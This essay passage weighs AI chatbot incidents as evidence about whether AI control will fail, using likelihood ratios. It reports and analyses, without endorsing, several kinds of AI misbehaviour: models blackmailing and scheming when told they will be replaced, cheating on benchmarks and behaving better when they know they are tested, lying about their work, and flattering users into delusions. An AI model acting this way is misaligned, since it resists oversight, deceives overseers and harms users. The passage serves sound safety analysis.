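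The likelihood ratios here are invented, since nobody has measured one for a real incident, but to pick one, people have to say what they think caused the incident. xAI apparently put a faulty prompt live without testing it. A careless company could do that whether or not careful companies will eventually succeed at controlling AI, so a ratio near 1.1 seems about right for Grok's praise of Hitler. GPT-4o's flattery deserves more weight, because OpenAI had a written rule against it, tested the model, and still released it to people who did nothing to provoke the flattery. But a technology that ends up safe can also have early failures like that, so even 1.5 may be too high.

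| Starting estimate | After one incident with a ratio of 1.1 | After one incident with a ratio of 1.5 | After three independent incidents, each with a ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5% | 7% | 15% |
| 30% | 32% | 39% | 59% |
| 70% | 72% | 78% | 89% |

Two people who start at 5% and 70% can agree on the ratio for every incident and still end up far apart, because most of their disagreement comes from what they believed before any chatbot misbehaved.

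Some developers have revised their risk estimates after incidents. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

### Incidents that share a cause

Multiplying by 1.5 three times is valid only if the incidents are independent, meaning that hearing about one would not change how strongly anyone expected the others. Counting ten screenshots of Grok praising Hitler at 1.5 each would raise a 30% estimate to 96%, even though a single code change triggered nearly all of those posts. Anyone who had seen the first screenshot would have expected the other nine, so the ratio for each of those is about 1.

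Grok's faulty prompts of February, May and July 2025 shared a subtler cause, xAI's poor control over what went into the prompt. The February fault revealed this weakness, which made the later ones less surprising. Someone who gives the first fault a ratio of 1.5 might reasonably give the second 1.1 and the third 1.05, ending at about 43% rather than the 59% in the table.

A shared cause weakens the evidence from several chatbot failures only if that cause would be present even if the pessimists were wrong. If Bing's threats, GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's posts all happened because current training methods are inadequate, then the shared cause is the one the pessimists allege, and each incident would strengthen their case.

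Barnett and colleagues reproduce a list of six kinds of evidence from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book: Claude Opus 4's blackmail and scheming, models that let a person die in an experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating, Grok's antisemitism, ChatGPT's flattery, and chatbots that drove users to delusion or suicide. The first two overlap, since both include staged tests of how models respond to being replaced, and flattery probably contributed to the delusions. The list is therefore weaker evidence than six independent items would be.

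The list's value as evidence also depends on which theories are being compared. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their theory that AI systems have alien drives with the theory that it is easy to make AI nice, and the list favours theirs. Their theory does worse against the reply from Barnett and colleagues that these are human traits, at least on antisemitism. Both comparisons can be correct, since a likelihood ratio compares only two particular hypotheses.

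### Unlimited attempts

Screenshots are a biased sample because the worst answers spread the furthest. Suppose one chatbot gives a shocking answer in one conversation in a million, and another does so in one in ten million. If users have ten million conversations with each, the first will almost certainly produce at least one screenshot, and the second has a 63% chance of doing so. After a hundred million conversations, both almost certainly will have, so a single screenshot doesn't help tell the two chatbots apart.

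Mowshowitz wrote that the examples in his own collection of Grok's posts were "very obviously" cherry-picked and partly engineered, since users get "unlimited shots on goal" when they try to make a chatbot say something outrageous. Comparing chatbots removes some of this bias, because people try to embarrass all of them. Grok still stands out, which is evidence about xAI more than about the technology.

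Barnett and colleagues discount examples drawn from jailbreaks almost entirely, because they see no reason to expect superhuman systems to face inputs chosen by an adversary. That is doubtful for any system that reads web pages or email, since strangers can write those. Their argument is stronger when the concern is accidents in ordinary use.

Posted examples can also understate how often chatbots fail. People post the answers that shock them, but a user whom a chatbot has flattered or misled may be delighted and see no reason to post the answer. Finding these failures requires looking at a random sample of conversations.

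### Where 76,000 conversations a day comes from

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale for their potential to distort the user's sense of reality. "Severe" meant that the chatbot had confirmed a delusion, such as a government plot against the user, or had supplied fabricated information. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) was rated severe.

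Sharma and colleagues then imagined a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% of which is 76,000. MIRI's memo gives this figure as a conservative estimate but leaves out the assumption about traffic. Sharma and colleagues considered 100 million conservative because ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users. But the rate came from Claude alone, and they expect rates to differ substantially between chatbots, so the true daily total across all chatbots could be well above or below 76,000.

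The ratings are also approximate. The model's rating was within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but by that measure, a "moderate" conversation that the model called "severe" would count as agreement. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly put 4 in every 10,000 ordinary conversations into the top level, those mistakes would make up about half of the conversations rated severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise rates.

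A conversation with the potential for harm does not necessarily lead to harm. Researchers found signs that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations. They think this is probably an underestimate, since people who act on a delusion may never come back to say so. In these cases, users sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or lost money, and most continued to hold the belief.

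The daily total matters to a health authority, but the rate is more informative about control. A rate of one in 1,300 means that Anthropic steers Claude's typical behaviour well without guaranteeing it. A large denominator can also make failures seem rarer than they are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four serious incidents among 481 million transcripts, but only 9.2 million of those transcripts had shown possible signs of internet access.

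A less quotable finding by Sharma and colleagues bears more directly on the argument's second premise, that the failures show the limits of the methods. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. OpenAI had added this kind of signal to GPT-4o's training. The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like and supplies rewards during training. They used one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts designed to bring out the problem, choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed how often disempowering answers appeared. Ordinary training of this kind apparently does little to correct the fault.

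### Whether good behaviour counts too

Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of counting only the evidence that supports their view. They say the pair treat Grok's antisemitism as evidence but dismiss an AI's insistence that it is friendly as "just not very much evidence" of what it is like inside. Barnett and colleagues reply that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, often after giving it new tools, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. They call a theory that fits any observation unfalsifiable.

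Probability theory supports them up to a point. Someone's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. With F for a failure of control and I for an incident:

P(F) = P(F given I) × P(I) + P(F given no I) × P(no I)

Someone who raises their estimate of the risk after an incident like Grok's outburst has to lower it after a year without one to be consistent. Otherwise, their later estimate would, on average, be higher than the one they started with.

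A serious incident and a year without one can change the estimated chance that control will fail by very different amounts. Suppose that the chance of an incident somewhere in the industry this year is 90% if control is going to fail and 60% if it isn't. An incident is then 1.5 times as likely if control will fail, so it would raise a 30% estimate to 39%. A year without one would lower the estimate to about 10%, because such a year is four times as likely if control will succeed. Now suppose the chances are 3% and 2%, as they might be for one careful company. An incident would still raise the estimate to 39%, but a year without one would lower it only to 29.8%.

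Pessimists can therefore say without contradiction that a polite chatbot is weak evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers trained the chatbot "over and over and over" until it said friendly things, so it would say them whatever it was like underneath. This is a good reason to discount what a chatbot says about itself, but a weaker reason to discount years of ordinary work, during which a system with bad aims and little skill at hiding them would sometimes have revealed them. Current models are not very good at hiding their aims, so their good behaviour is stronger evidence than the same behaviour from a much more capable system would be.

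Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, gives a more careful version of the reply in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried because he thinks developers have not yet met the difficult part of alignment. People can still read a transcript and judge whether the model misbehaved. The misaligned characters researchers have found tend to write their intentions openly in their reasoning. Companies had also done little training on tasks such as running a business for months. Such training would reward a system for gathering money and influence and for protecting its goals from change.

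In early 2024, Hubinger estimated a 5–10% chance of catastrophe from pretraining alone, 10–15% from training that accidentally favours a misaligned character, and 20–25% from training on long tasks in the world. By late 2025 he had cut the first estimate to 1–5%, because models fresh from pretraining had kept behaving like text predictors as they grew. He gave no new figures for the others. He therefore treated good behaviour as evidence only against the specific risk it bore on. If companies train heavily on long tasks and the resulting systems stay well behaved and easy to read, his estimate for that risk should fall too.

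Pessimists also answer that they have made plenty of predictions that could have failed, such as that AI would act as an agent, which some people thought would never happen. That is fair, but it doesn't help against an optimist who expects the same developments up to the final step. Nothing that happens before that step can show which view is right, so the optimist's prediction about it is just as untested as the pessimist's.

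### Two predictions from 2023

Trends in chatbot failures are better evidence than single incidents, since every generation of chatbot faces a similar crowd of people trying to embarrass it. In 2023, two writers made opposite predictions about the trend.

After seeing the Bing screenshots, Hubinger suggested in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* that Microsoft was using a larger model than ChatGPT's, and that failures like Bing's might be harder to remove from larger models. He was right about the model, which was an early version of GPT-4. Quintin Pope wrote later that year that each of OpenAI's assistants, up to and including GPT-4, had been more robustly aligned than the last, and that he saw no strong reason to expect a sudden reversal. Both men were describing GPT-4 at different stages of its training.

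Evidence from early 2025 seemed to count against Pope's view. Developers had begun to use much more reinforcement learning, and the resulting models cheated and lied. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that OpenAI's o3 lied a lot and that early versions of Claude Opus 4 set records for deception. MIRI cites Apollo Research's finding from the same year that more capable models schemed more, which is close to what Hubinger had feared.

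Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well". Anthropic measures alignment with automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored much better in September 2025 than the models of May, and Opus 4.5 scored better again in November. OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. After some fairly simple additional training, blackmail and similar misbehaviour in Anthropic's office scenarios fell to "essentially 0" from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike is more optimistic than ever, but he adds that Claude is easy enough to steer that someone could also make an evil version of it.

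The record for 2026 is more mixed. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. In September, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. When tested as an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

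All these comparisons depend on the tests. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a company that calls a model safer than its predecessor means that the model scored better on evaluations somebody built. Claude Fable 5.2 illustrates the problem. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), based on a couple of days of testing in November, reported that the model took forbidden shortcuts in about 10% of attempts on a benchmark, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. But in one environment where it often cheated, telling it that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut its cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence had barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also seemed to lie about its work roughly as often as Opus 5.5.

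Anthropic's own readings of its models' internal activity are further evidence of this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The percentages don't show whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, and cheema complains that Anthropic has published little about this.

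A safety test might make a model look worse than it would in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), at OpenAI, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its score substantially, raising it if the description was right and lowering it if the description was wrong. A model that misreads the purpose of a test can therefore fail where it would have behaved well in real use.

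Evidence from ordinary use isn't reassuring either, though it is hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, and were still more common at the end of the year, when Anthropic's audit scores had improved greatly. The sharp rise roughly coincided with the launch of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it may instead reflect a change in who leaves ratings or a greater willingness to confide in a chatbot.

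Hubinger's hypothesis has failed in its simple form, because today's much larger models rarely behave like Bing, and he himself now rates most of them well aligned. Pope was right about the overall direction but wrong to expect steady improvement. Both were talking about systems whose behaviour people can check. Leike says developers are still working "on easy mode". Once people can't understand a model's actions, he argues, improving its score would be like optimising for a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

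Some researchers have changed their estimates a great deal. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. That change implies he treated what he had learned as roughly 8 to 19 times as likely if humanity survives as if AI causes extinction. Cancelling it out would take five to seven independent incidents, each 1.5 times as likely if AI causes extinction. Ryan Greenblatt also thinks some methods of supervising AI have worked better than he expected, but he expects many to fail once models are far beyond human ability.

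### Older claims the incidents refute

One genuine counterexample refutes a claim that something never happens, however many attempts it took to find. Alexander thought ChatGPT had refuted one such claim, the reassurance that AI does only what its programmers tell it to do. GPT-4o's flattery is a good counterexample because OpenAI's written rules forbade it, whereas Grok's remarks about South Africa are a poor one because somebody had changed its prompt. Nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to flatter, although a defender can correctly say that the computer still carried out its calculations exactly.

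Barnett and colleagues hold a subtler belief, that "You do get what you train for." They compare training to an upbringing, in which a person raised where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. GPT-4o fits this quite well, because OpenAI rewarded answers that users liked and got a model that tried to please them, though that was not what OpenAI wanted. The goblins fit less well, since OpenAI had rewarded them only under one personality and they spread to the others. The models that learned to write insecure code and began praising Nazis also fit less well.

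Pessimists did not foresee all of these failures either, and Yudkowsky admits that he did not foresee the MechaHitler episode. The episode can still support his view if it should have surprised optimists more than pessimists.

Some old worries have also lost force. Transformer notes that in 2019 three leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, debated whether AI could be made to understand human values. The leading systems of the time, such as AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing millions of games against themselves, and it was hard to see how they would pick up morality. Pretraining on human writing has largely answered that question, but a model that can state a value does not always act on it, as in the case of ChatGPT and delusions.
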